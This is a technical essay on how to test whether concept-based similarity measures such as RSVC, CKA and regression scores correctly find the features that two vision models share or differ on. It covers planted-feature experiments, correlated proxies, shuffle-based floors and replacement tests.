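Nobody knows exactly what DINO and DINOv2 encode about siamangs, so nobody can say whether RDX correctly described how the two models differ. Testing whether a measure works requires models with a difference that the experimenter created and therefore knows.

### The pink-square experiment

Kondapaneni and colleagues deliberately created such a difference to test RSVC. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on NABirds, a collection of labelled bird photographs, and added a pink square 20 pixels wide at a random position in some of the photographs. For one network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the photographs of common eiders, a species of sea duck, so it was a useful clue to the species. For the other, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it gave no clue to the species and the network should have learned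 to ignore it. Both networks classified about 34 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

In the test, every eider photograph had a pink square. The square's presence still varied from patch to patch, because a square this small touches only about two of RSVC's 16 patches on average.

RSVC found a concept in the first network that responds to the square. A regression from the second network's neurons could not predict this concept, and the similarity score was about 0.0. The predictions were too low for patches with the square and too high for patches of background, so the second network apparently doesn't distinguish the two. Two other eider concepts, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for water, scored high. RSVC can therefore detect a missing feature without giving low scores to the features that both networks encode.

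However, the experiment gave RSVC few opportunities to go wrong. Because the square's position was random, the second network had no proxy that the regression could use. The square was also easy to extract because it looks like nothing else in a bird photograph. It appeared against many backgrounds, so merging it with another feature would have done little to improve a factorization.

The test also included no pair of networks that both used the square. Such a pair should get a high score, and without it the test can't rule out that the regression fails for any feature this small and rare. The high scores for plumage and water don't fully settle this, because both cover much more of the picture.

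In another experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues changed the training data by increasing amounts. Two networks that differed only in their random seed had highly similar concepts. Leaving out all 169 waterbird classes increased the number of dissimilar concepts only slightly, although accuracy fell from 34 to 25 per cent. Adding photographs of cars increased the number much more, and pretraining on ImageNet increased it the most. This order is plausible, but nobody knows which concepts should have differed. The network trained without waterbirds may have learned the same features from other birds, or RSVC may have missed a real difference.

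### A test that crosses both sources of error

A stricter test could use four stickers instead of one: a pink square, a green circle, a blue triangle and a yellow star. The experimenter would paste them onto images small enough to serve as single patches. The first model in every pair encodes the square and the circle. The second model encodes the same two stickers in a "same" pair, and the triangle and the star in a "different" pair.

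1. Train the models on images in which all four stickers appear independently, and check what each model encodes.
2. Make several sets of test images. In each, the triangle accompanies the square, and the star accompanies the circle, with a correlation r of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9. All other pairs of stickers stay independent.
3. Score each pair of models on each test set under three conditions: with known concepts (directions fitted to the sticker labels), with correctly extracted concepts, and with the first model's square and circle merged into one concept.
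4. Score each pair again on images in which all four stickers vary independently, keeping the same concept directions.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds and count the errors.

Features can be correlated in the images used to train the models, extract the concepts, or compute the score, and the effects differ. If squares and triangles appear together during training, a model may learn either feature or a mixture, so the experimenter no longer knows how similar the models really are. This test therefore confines the correlation to the scoring images, and the experimenter merges the features by hand instead of waiting for them to merge.

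The check in step 1 is necessary even with independent stickers, because a network can retain features that its task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify objects by colour, shape or texture. The two features that a network wasn't trained to classify became harder to decode than they had been before training, but a linear classifier could still decode them better than chance. A network trained on the square and the circle might likewise retain some information about the triangle. If it does, a nonzero score for the triangle is correct and shouldn't count against the measure.

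One way to avoid this uncertainty is to construct the activations directly, by multiplying chosen sticker coefficients by chosen directions and adding noise. The right answer is then certain, but the activations may be less like those of a real network. It seems best to test a measure on both constructed activations and trained networks, and to trust it only if it passes both tests.

The test sets need to be fairly large. If each sticker appears in half of the images, a fraction (1 − r)/4 of the images show the square without the triangle, and the same fraction show the triangle without the square. At r = 0.9, that is 25 images of each kind in a set of 1,000. Only these 50 images can be used to tell that the two models encode different things.

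For the second condition in step 3, the experimenter can run a factorization or an SAE and keep the result if each sticker has one concept that closely matches it on independent images. The experimenter should also report runs where extraction fails, but separately, because an analyst with real photographs can't discard them. A split condition is easy to add, for example by giving the square one concept for the left half of the image and another for the right half.

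### Scores that no cut-off can separate

The matching score fails this test even with perfect detectors and no noise. The table shows the score for the first model's square concept, or for the merged concept that contains it.

| Pair | First model's concepts | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Known or correctly extracted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
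| Same | Square and circle merged | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Different | Known or correctly extracted | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Different | Square and circle merged | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

At r = 0, a pair of models that shares both features scores 0.71 because the extraction method merged them in one model. At r = 0.8, a pair that shares neither feature scores 0.80. No cut-off accepts the first pair and rejects the second, and a cut-off of 0.75 gets both wrong.

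Setting a different cut-off for each test set wouldn't be enough, even for an analyst who knew r. The same two scores both appear in the column for r = 0.8, because the merged stickers are independent whatever the correlation between square and triangle. Real photographs probably often cause the same problem. Within a single class, the extraction method may merge two loosely related features while two others nearly always occur together, and the false match then ranks above the real one.

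Merging is harder to notice when it happens in both models. If both dictionaries merge their two stickers, the same pair scores 1.00 and the different pair scores r, as they would if extraction had been correct.

The regression score handles merging better, as it did for the dog's ears and snout, and the same pair gets 1.00 in both conditions. The different pair gets r in both conditions, so the error from correlated features remains. Without noise, a cut-off of 0.95 would separate the two kinds of pair. But imperfect detectors can lower the same pair's score to 0.81, as in the earlier tail example, which is below the 0.90 that the different pair gets at r = 0.9.

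When the pairs are scored on independent images, as in step 4, the different pair's score drops to zero, the same pair's score stays at 1.00 or 0.71, and a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every pair correctly. A sound measure should separate the pairs with one cut-off at every level of correlation, either by using independent images or by correcting for the correlation in some other way.

For the regression score, the experimenter must choose between keeping the old weights in step 4 and fitting new ones. Suppose the second model has a noisy neuron for the square, which correlates with it at 0.8, and a perfect neuron for the triangle. On test images with r = 0.8, the regression weights both neurons equally and scores 0.88. On independent images, the score with the old weights falls to 0.57, because half of the prediction now comes from the irrelevant triangle neuron. Fitting new weights reduces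 that neuron's weight to zero and gives a score of 0.80. The score with the old weights indicates how much the original score relied on a proxy. A test of shared encoding needs new weights to measure how well the model encodes the square, because the old ones underrate models that encode both features.

### Counting false and missed matches

Each run produces a score, and a pair counts as a match if its score is above the cut-off. The false-match rate is the share of pairs whose members differ that score above the cut-off. The missed-match rate is the share of pairs whose members are the same that score below it. The experimenter should choose the cut-off using separate runs, then apply it unchanged to every combination of correlation and extraction condition.

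A reasonable criterion is that both rates stay below 5 per cent in every combination. An average over the combinations would mean little, because it depends on which correlations the experimenter included. A measure that passes only up to r = 0.6 may still be useful if the user knows roughly how strongly the features in the photographs are correlated.

Demonstrating an error rate below 5 per cent takes more runs than researchers usually report. At the 95 per cent confidence level, five runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 45 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 5 per cent takes 59 runs without an error. Several concepts from the same pair of models don't count as separate runs, since they depend on the same training and often on the same dictionary.

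The same models can be reused across all test sets and extraction conditions. Fifty-nine pairs of each kind, or 118 in total, are enough for the whole design, and the networks can be small. Each run should use new seeds for the models and the extraction method, and a new sample of images.

The stickers should also swap roles between runs, since some features produce lower scores than others even when two models share them. Using RSA, Hermann and Lampinen found an average similarity of 0.62 between two networks trained to report shape and 0.41 between two trained to report texture. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. The untrained pair would have passed a cut-off of 0.5 while the texture pair failed, and a test using only shapes would not have revealed this problem.

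### Sensitivity and specificity without named features

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt set a precedent for error rates of this kind by proposing that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. Because they were looking for differences, low sensitivity in their sense leads to false matches, and low specificity leads to missed ones.

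One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, assuming that the same layer in two such models should be similar. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis, failed because it put the seventh layers of two models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, distinguishing the other model's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same model.

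One test of sensitivity is to delete a layer's principal components (the directions along which its activations vary), starting with those along which they vary least, and record when each measure reports a difference larger than the one between two random seeds. For the last layer of BERT, CKA passed this threshold only after 97 per cent of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a linear classifier for sentence sentiment had already fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50). Projection-weighted CCA passed it after about 55 per cent were deleted, when accuracy was still 75 per cent. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, passed it at about 85 per cent.

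CKA fails here because it gives strong features more weight, as in the earlier example of two networks that shared one strong feature and scored 0.99. The experiment also shows that the components CKA gives little weight can matter to a task.

Ding and colleagues replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a graded one. They chose a reference representation, usually the one with the highest accuracy on some task. They then calculated how far every other representation was from the reference, both in accuracy and according to the similarity measure, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. They did this for 30,480 examples from language and vision models, with several tasks. In one set of models, no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data significantly better than chance.

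This procedure needs no knowledge of a model's features, so it works for any trained network. But accuracy is a poor guide to which features two models share. A network that relies on the square and one that relies on the triangle may be equally accurate, in which case a measure that correctly scores them as different is penalized. Ding and colleagues recognize that each task captures only one aspect of what a network does, and look for measures that perform well across many tasks. Using more tasks helps only if at least one of them requires the square without the triangle.

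### Generated images with controlled features

Hermann and Lampinen's images come closer to the sticker design. Their Trifeature dataset combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, for 100,000 images. Each object has a random position and rotation. To correlate shape with colour, they matched each shape with a colour and varied how often the match held. If the match held with a probability of 0.5, half of the triangles might be red and the rest some other colour.

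Researchers trained networks on images in which two features predicted the answer equally well. When the features were shape and colour, the networks mostly learned colour, and when they were shape and texture, the networks mostly learned shape. The preferred feature was always the one easier to decode from an untrained network. This confirms that correlated features in training images make it hard to know what a model encodes.

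The RSA comparison used 10,000 images in which all three features were independent. Similarity depended mainly on the feature the networks had learned to predict, even when another feature had been strongly correlated with it during training. This is good evidence about what the networks learned, but it doesn't show how RSA would behave if features were correlated in the test images. The experiment also didn't include concept extraction, and each condition had only five runs.

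Both gaps would be easy to fill. The 100,000 images contain every combination of features, so an experimenter can select correlated test sets from them without training new networks. If a proportion p of each shape has its matched colour and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine colours, the correlation between "triangle" and "red" is (p − 0.1)/0.9, so p = 0.82 gives r = 0.8. A network that identifies colour and one that identifies shape could serve as a pair of networks that differ, but the experimenter would first need to check how much each still encodes of the other's feature. Colour may be a bad choice because it could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network.

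The Elements dataset addresses merging. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated images of small objects, controlling each object's colour, shape, texture and other properties. They used the images to study concept activation vectors, which are concept directions derived from labelled examples instead of a factorization. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations for images with a feature from those for other images, and the separating direction becomes the concept.

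Networks were trained on three versions of the dataset. When red and triangle were independent, their directions were unrelated. When only triangles could be red, the directions were slightly similar. When red and triangle always appeared together, the directions were almost as similar as two directions for the same feature. Directions for features that exclude each other, such as red and blue, tended to point in opposite ways, so the red direction also encoded "not blue".

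Merging also produced a misleading result in a common test of which concepts a network uses. The test measures how often moving an image's activations along a concept direction raises the output for a class. In the second version, red appeared to contribute to the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. Yet the network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among the 5,000 test images, so it probably didn't rely on colour.

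Nicolson and colleagues varied the correlation and measured its effect on concepts, which is half of what a fair test requires. But they trained separate networks on each version of the dataset, so the models changed along with the concepts. A network trained only on images where red appears with a triangle may represent the two as one thing, and a single direction for both would then describe the network accurately. Mueller and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their experiment with generated sentences by keeping the language models fixed. Neither study compared the features of two models.

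To test a similarity measure with Elements, one could train all the networks on the first version and use the other two only to find concepts. Any merging would then come from the extraction method. A second network, trained on classes that depend on triangles but not colour, would show whether the merged direction produces a false match for red.

### Recovering the model that produced the data

In some fields, it is standard to test a measure on simulated data with a known source. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tests a method similar to the regression score this way. Researchers use the method to identify which vision model best matches human perception. Participants see three photographs and choose the odd one out, and researchers fit a linear transformation of each model's activations to predict those choices.

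Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to about 4.5 million real choices. They then picked one model, generated artificial choices from its predictions, and added enough randomness to match the inconsistency of real participants. They fitted all 20 models to these artificial choices from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated them was the best at predicting new artificial choices. They did this 30 times for each model, or 600 times for each amount of data.

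With a few thousand artificial choices, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Reducing every model to 500 dimensions, which gave them all the same number of adjustable weights, didn't help. The errors were also systematic, since one version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had generated the data.

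Less flexible transformations identified the right model more reliably but predicted human choices less well. The same trade-off probably applies to concept scores, because a regression flexible enough to compensate for merging can also combine proxies.

This test measures error rates more thoroughly than the other existing tests because it uses many repetitions and realistic noise. But its task is to identify models, and two models can encode the same features in different proportions, so choosing the wrong model isn't necessarily a false match in the sense that matters here. The experiment also doesn't control the correlations in the photographs, so it can't show how much they contributed to the errors.

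Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the candidate models disagree. For a square model and a triangle model, these are the images that show exactly one of the two stickers. Such images make up half of a test set in which the stickers appear independently, but only a tenth of one in which their correlation is r = 0.8.

### Synthetic shared and private features

Two papers from 2026 tested joint methods on synthetic activations with known features. Dhimoila and colleagues, whose InterVenchA benchmark uses real models, also generated two sets of activations, each encoding 32 features, with exactly four active in any example. The two sets shared either all 32 features, eight or none. Features that only one set encoded are called private.

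They trained an SAE on each set and counted a feature as recovered if a concept correlated with it at 0.8 or more. SAEs trained only to reconstruct the activations recovered every private feature, but they gave a shared feature the same concept number in both sets only 2.5 per cent of the time. Adding the translation loss raised this to 97.5 per cent, and the SAEs still recovered nearly all the private features.

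To look for false matches, the researchers counted pairs of concepts that had the same number and a statistically significant correlation but did not stand for the same feature. When the sets shared nothing, there were on average at most 0.2 such pairs per run, out of 64. This low rate corresponds only to the r = 0 column of the sticker table, because the private features of one set were independent of those of the other. Dhimoila and colleagues state that the test doesn't cover private features that depend on one another.

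Another of their results suggests how correlated features might affect the test. When the two sets shared all 32 features and the SAEs learned only to reconstruct, about 26 of the 32 pairs were false matches. This is probably due to how they generated the data. Exactly four features are active at a time, so the presence of one makes each of the others slightly less likely, which gives their coefficients a correlation of about −0.02. With 20,000 test examples, even this weak correlation can be statistically significant. A tail concept and a wing concept with a correlation of 0.8 would almost certainly pass the same test. Statistical significance is therefore the wrong criterion for a match unless different features are strictly independent.

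The researchers also changed one shared feature at a time in one set and translated the change into the other. With all the losses combined, at least 95 per cent of the shared features had matching concepts, but the translated change had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the correct direction. Coefficients can be highly correlated even if changing a feature in one model has a different effect in the other, so this intervention would be a useful addition to the sticker test.

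Jiralerspong and Bricken came closest to combining the two sources of error. They generated activations for two artificial models from 2,048 features, of which 51 were exclusive to each model, and applied a random transformation to the second model's feature directions to imitate a different architecture. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained several kinds of crosscoder with dictionaries of different sizes. Some dictionaries had fewer concepts than there were features, so the crosscoder had to merge features or leave some out.

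They reported how many exclusive features each crosscoder found and how many concepts it wrongly labeled as exclusive, averaged over five seeds. A shared feature labeled as exclusive is a missed match. If the crosscoder fails to find an exclusive feature, it may have combined that feature with one from the other model, which is a false match, or the dictionary may lack the feature altogether. The gain from reserving concepts for each model, described earlier, was largest with small dictionaries.

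The main comparison varies the size of the dictionary but not the strength of the correlations. The published settings make most correlations weak, so few exclusive features are strongly correlated with a feature in the other model. A crosscoder could do well on this data and still combine tail and wing when they are correlated at r = 0.8. When it makes an error, the results don't show whether correlated features or a shortage of concepts caused it.

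None of these tests compares two models with known features while varying both the correlation in the test images and the quality of extraction. Jiralerspong and Bricken's generator could do this with only modest changes. An experimenter could pair each exclusive feature of one model with an exclusive feature of the other, raise the correlation within pairs from 0 to 0.9, and repeat this for each dictionary size. The last step, scoring again on data where the paired features are independent, would suit Universal and Coupled SAEs better than crosscoders, which have no separate coefficients for each model.

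## Checking a score when the true answer is unknown

Tests with planted differences show how often a measure goes wrong, but an analyst comparing DINO with MAE doesn't know how the two models truly differ. The analyst can still estimate what the score would be if the models encoded the same things, and what it would be if they had nothing in common. The analyst can also hold a suspected proxy constant, or edit it out of the photographs, and see how much of the score remains.

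### What two equivalent models would score

RSVC's same-model baseline, which predicts a concept from its own model's neurons, gives a ceiling for that concept's cross-model score. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that more important concepts in the ResNets tended to have higher baselines. If an important ResNet concept has a low cross-model score, it is therefore unlikely that the regression was unable to reproduce the concept from any neurons. This explanation is harder to rule out for the ViT concepts with low baselines.

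Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed gives another ceiling. The researchers fine-tuned DINO twice on bird photographs, and the regression scores between the two versions averaged 0.89 in both directions. The average for DINO and MAE was 0.80 with either seed. The two versions of DINO therefore fall 0.11 short of a perfect score, which is more than half of the 0.20 shortfall between DINO and MAE.

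The remaining 0.09 may overstate the effect of pretraining. Both versions of DINO started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the fine-tuning. Two DINO networks pretrained separately might well score below 0.89. The ceiling also comes from a single pair of DINO seeds, with no matching pair for MAE.

A few comparisons with known causes are helpful between the ceiling and the floor, and the ResNet-18 experiments on bird photographs provide them. Leaving out waterbirds changed the concepts only slightly, but accuracy remained nine percentage points lower even after the researchers retrained the classifier on all the birds.

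In the car experiment, a network trained on birds and cars together reached 37 per cent accuracy on the combined task. The bird-only network reached 26 per cent after its classifier was retrained on both. This 11-point gap is close to the gap for waterbirds, but dissimilar concepts increased far more in the car experiment, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to how much the concepts differed.

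The increase occurred in both directions, so the bird-only network also had concepts that the other couldn't predict. The concepts exclusive to the network trained on cars included the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang, which the bird-only network partly confused with the colour blue, and features common to Mercedes cars. The bird-only network's exclusive concepts were harder to interpret, though one seemed to respond to sandy textures. The researchers picked these examples by eye from concepts with low similarity and a large effect on the output. An analyst could use such comparisons as reference points if the dataset, layer and number of concepts are the same.

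### What untrained networks would score

Two networks with random weights have learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from the architecture, the images or the measure. In the experiment that led to deconfounded CKA, the similarity score between two such networks reached 0.99.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, give a clear example of two similar-looking measures with very different floors. They compared 44 vision and language models. For each pair, they reduced both representations to the same number of dimensions, equalized the variance of those dimensions, and rotated one representation onto the other. With aᵢ and bᵢ the two models' resulting vectors for image i, they then computed

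$$
\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\cos(a_i-b_i,\;a_j-b_j)
$$

The expression on the left measures how similar the direction from image i to image j is in the two models. It averaged 0.45 for pairs of trained vision models and was near zero for random networks. The expression on the right measures how similar the gap between the models is for the two images. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, including random networks.

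The values are high because the two models' average activations differ. Suppose the gap for each image is a constant vector plus an unrelated, image-specific part. If the constant part has nine times the squared length of the image-specific part, the cosine is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, regardless of what the models encode. Shang and colleagues included this measure as a control. Without the random networks, a reader might have taken 0.9 as strong evidence that the models agree.

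The floor must be computed with the same processing as the score. When Shang and colleagues kept 20 dimensions instead of 500, the average score for trained vision models rose from 0.45 to 0.69. They also generated artificial representations with a known correlation. A rotation recovered a correlation of 0.3 almost exactly, but an unrestricted linear map gave 0.40, even on held-out data. A floor computed with a rotation would therefore be too low for a score that uses a more flexible map.

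For RSVC, the analyst can replace the second model with an untrained copy and rerun the regressions to get a floor for the score. Each concept should have its own floor because a regression can decode some features, such as colour in Hermann and Lampinen's images, from an untrained network. If a concept for blue scores 0.85 against a trained model and 0.80 against an untrained one, training has contributed little to the score, though the trained model may still encode blue.

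### Shuffling the images

Another way to get a floor is to pair one model's activations with the other model's activations for different photographs. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a correction for any similarity measure with a known maximum. The analyst shuffles the photographs many times, computes the score each time, and finds a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

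$$
s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)
$$

For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.36 becomes (0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.38. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

The threshold for CKA can be high. For two unrelated representations, each with d independent neurons of equal variance, measured on n images, Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared covariances between the two sets of neurons add up to d²/(n − 1) on average, although every true covariance is zero. Dividing by the corresponding sums within each representation gives a CKA of roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.72 for 2,048 neurons and 800 images. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, which lowers the score, but wider layers still tend to score higher even when the representations are no more similar. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbours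 gives unrelated representations a much lower average score, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images.

Huh and colleagues' 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models become more alike as they become more capable, even across images and text. Larger models also have wider layers, and more of them, so their scores could rise without any real convergence. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Before calibration, linear CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for the proportion of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

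Some researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure behind this conclusion differ both in scale and in what they compare. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA covers all pairs and depends on the size of their similarities. The difference between their results is therefore hard to attribute to scale alone.

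### The largest of ten correlations

Many studies score every pair of layers and report the highest score, which increases with the number of pairs even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't fix this. The analyst has to apply the same shuffle to all layers, take the maximum score, and repeat, which gives a floor for the reported maximum.

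RSVC's matching score is also a maximum, taken over ten concepts. If two columns of coefficients are unrelated, the standard deviation of the correlation between them is about

$$
\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,\rho_1\rho_2}{N}}
$$

where N is the number of patches, m is the number of patches per image, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between patches of the same image in the two columns. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For RSVC's 50 images with 16 patches each, this gives the following floors.

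| Correlation between patches of an image | Standard deviation | Average of the largest of ten | Exceeded 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

In the top row, the 800 patches are independent. In the bottom row, all 16 patches of an image have the same coefficients, so the 800 patches provide only 50 independent observations. Real patches fall between these two cases. A concept for indoor lighting would be close to the bottom row, and one for a small, rare object would be close to the top.

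Averaging the matching scores over many concepts and classes reduces the scatter but not the upward shift. If patches of the same image are nearly identical, an average of 0.25 over 1,000 classes is hardly above chance, even if the average is precise.

The analyst should therefore shuffle whole images and keep their patches together. Shuffling the 800 patches individually would produce the top row of the table even when the bottom row is correct. Gröger and colleagues say more generally that a shuffle has to preserve any grouping in the samples.

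The order of patches within an image also affects the floor. If each patch keeps its place, the top row of one photograph is paired with the top row of another, and both often show sky. The floor then includes the similarity between two concepts that arises only because they tend to appear in the same part of the image, which is usually what an analyst wants.

For SAE concepts that span many classes, the analyst can shuffle photographs within each class. Suppose bluejays make up a tenth of the photographs, and one model has a tail concept and the other a wing concept, each active in half of the bluejay photographs and nowhere else. If tail and wing are independent among bluejays, their correlation over the whole dataset is still 0.47, because both concepts distinguish bluejays from everything else. Shuffling across the whole dataset gives a floor near zero, while shuffling within classes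 gives 0.47. The within-class floor equals the original correlation, so class alone accounts for the similarity between the two concepts.

Regression scores need less correction because RSVC tests them on held-out images, where unrelated predictions score zero on average. Individual scores still scatter around that average, and the scatter can be large when there are few test images. RSVC's last-layer comparison takes two and a half hours, so refitting every regression for each of 200 shuffles would take 500 hours. Keeping the fitted weights and shuffling only the test images would be faster.

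None of these floors corrects for proxies, and neither do the shuffled coefficients of Cornet and colleagues. The tail model and wing model score 0.8 on the 100 photographs, far above the threshold of about 0.17 for a single pair of concepts, and calibration lowers the score only to 0.76.

### Holding a labelled feature constant

If the analyst suspects a particular proxy and has labels for it, a partial correlation shows how much of the score remains without it. Let u be the tail concept's coefficients, û the prediction from the other model, and z the label for a blue wing:

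$$
r_{u\hat u\cdot z}=\frac{r_{u\hat u}-r_{uz}\,r_{\hat uz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{uz}^2)(1-r_{\hat uz}^2)}}
$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between what is left of u and û after subtracting the best linear prediction of each from z. Suppose the regression score is 0.6, and the wing has a correlation of 0.8 with the concept and 0.75 with the prediction. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the wing accounts for the whole score. If the score were 0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.50.

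A result of zero doesn't prove that the second model lacks a tail feature. The lasso may have dropped a weak tail neuron because a strong wing neuron predicted the concept better. To check, the analyst can subtract the wing's contribution from both the target and the neurons, then refit the regression.

Labelling errors quickly weaken the correction. If a wing is visible in half the photographs and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the labels correlate at 0.9 with the true feature. The correlations of 0.8 and 0.75 shrink to 0.72 and 0.675, and the partial correlation is 0.22 instead of zero. With 15 per cent of labels wrong, it rises to 0.43. Even a yes-or-no label that is always right can leave some of the correlation uncorrected, because a concept may respond to how much of the wing is visible, which the label doesn't record.

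Unlabeled proxies still raise the score after an analyst controls for the labeled ones. In the earlier example, five proxies together gave a regression score of 0.83 for a feature that the second model didn't encode. Controlling for one of them lowers the score to 0.77, and controlling for four lowers it only to 0.43. An analyst who labels the most obvious proxy and sees little change may wrongly conclude that proxies aren't the problem.

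When tail and wing almost always appear together, the correction makes the score too low and hides real agreement. Suppose both models detect the tail, each with a correlation of 0.9, so that the score is 0.81. Controlling for the wing lowers the score to 0.61 if the wing's correlation with the tail is 0.8, and to 0.29 if that correlation is 0.95. This happens because controlling for the wing removes most of the variation in the tail and leaves the detectors' errors. The estimate also becomes unstable, because in a set of 1,000 photographs where each feature appears in half and their correlation is 0.95, only about 25 show one feature without the other. With perfect correlation and perfect detectors, the formula gives 0/0.

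Camera angle is a good label to control for because it affects whether the tail and wing are visible. Controlling for a label that depends on both, such as "whole bird visible", can create a spurious correlation between them. For example, if tail and wing are independent, each visible in half the photographs, and the label applies only when both are visible, controlling for it creates a partial correlation of −0.5.

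### The replacement test

Correlations don't show whether an error in a concept's coefficients would change what the model does. RSVC's replacement test addresses this by inserting the predicted coefficients into the model that the concept came from. For one concept at a time, the analyst:

1. copies the first model's coefficients U₁ and replaces the concept's column with the values predicted from the second model;
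2. multiplies the result by W₁ to get activations, and passes these through the first model's classifier;
3. repeats both steps with values predicted from the first model's own neurons, and compares the results.

The comparison measures the distance between the two sets of activations, the difference between the two sets of class probabilities, and the share of patches where the predicted classes match. Using the first model's predictions as the reference excludes errors that would occur even without a second model.

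Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted each measure against the drop in correlation from the same-model score to the cross-model score. When the drop was larger, the distance between activations was also larger, and for important concepts, the class probabilities and predicted classes changed more. These trends roughly held for all four model pairs.

The first trend follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Only one column differs, so the distance for each patch is the error in the coefficient times the length of the concept's direction. With a linear classifier, the change in each class output is also proportional to the error. Changes in the predicted class are more informative because they also depend on how close the classifier was to choosing another class.

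DINO and MAE had smaller drops in correlation than the other pairs, but replacing their concepts changed the outputs about as much. Two models can therefore have a high average similarity, such as 0.80, and still differ in ways that affect the classifier's output. The cause could be the bird dataset or the pretraining.

A proxy can pass this test on ordinary photographs. In the set of 100, the wing best predicts a tail value of 0.9 when it is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. Suppose each unit of the tail concept adds 3 to the bluejay output and nothing to any other class. Replacing the actual tail values with the predicted ones changes that output by only 0.3 in the 90 photographs that show both features or neither. It raises the output by 2.7 in the five that show only the wing, which can't change a prediction that was already "bluejay". The output falls by 2.7 only in the five that show a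 tail and no wing, so at least 95 predictions stay the same unless some decisions were very close.

The result needs its own chance baseline, which the analyst can get by shuffling the real tail coefficients among the photographs. About a quarter of the photographs then lose a tail that was there, so at least 75 per cent of the predictions stay the same. If the tail decides the answer in only one photograph in five, the figure for shuffled coefficients rises to about 95 per cent and the figure for the wing to about 99 per cent, so a match of 95 per cent would be no better than chance.

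Smith and colleagues showed an extreme version of the same problem when they stitched clustered random noise into an image classifier. Stitching is more flexible than the replacement test, however, because it trains a new layer.

### The same answer for different reasons

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar and Ahuja, shows that matching a model's top class is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. A concept-based explanation lists the concepts in an image and how important each one is for a class. Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's coefficient by its importance, add up the products for each class, and compare the result with the model's real outputs. One of their error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

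RSVC takes its extraction procedure from CRAFT. In a test on a ResNet-50 with five concepts per class, CRAFT's explanations had the same top class as the model for 90.6 per cent of images, but their average error was 0.878. For example, if the model gives "bluejay" a probability of 0.98 and the explanation gives it 0.10, with the rest spread thinly over other classes, "bluejay" is the top class in both, but the error is 0.88. A sparse autoencoder did best, matching the top class for 99.2 per cent of images with an average error of 0.195.

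Part of CRAFT's large error comes from applying concepts found in one class's images to images of other classes. RSVC stays within a class and keeps the model's own classifier, so it may do better. But its replacement test compares two reconstructions that both omit whatever the factorization left out. If the omitted part affects the classifier's decision, the test won't reveal the loss. The analyst should also run the classifier on the original activations to see how much the first reconstruction already changes its output.

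Kumar and Ahuja checked their method by deliberately making explanations worse. They started with the model's real weights, which give a perfect explanation, then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. With random importances, the explanation still gave the right top class 97.5 per cent of the time, but the error in the probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862. One earlier measure was unaffected by the random importances because it never used them. Another gave a better top-class result for completely random explanations (97.6 per cent) than for the perfect one (9 per cent).

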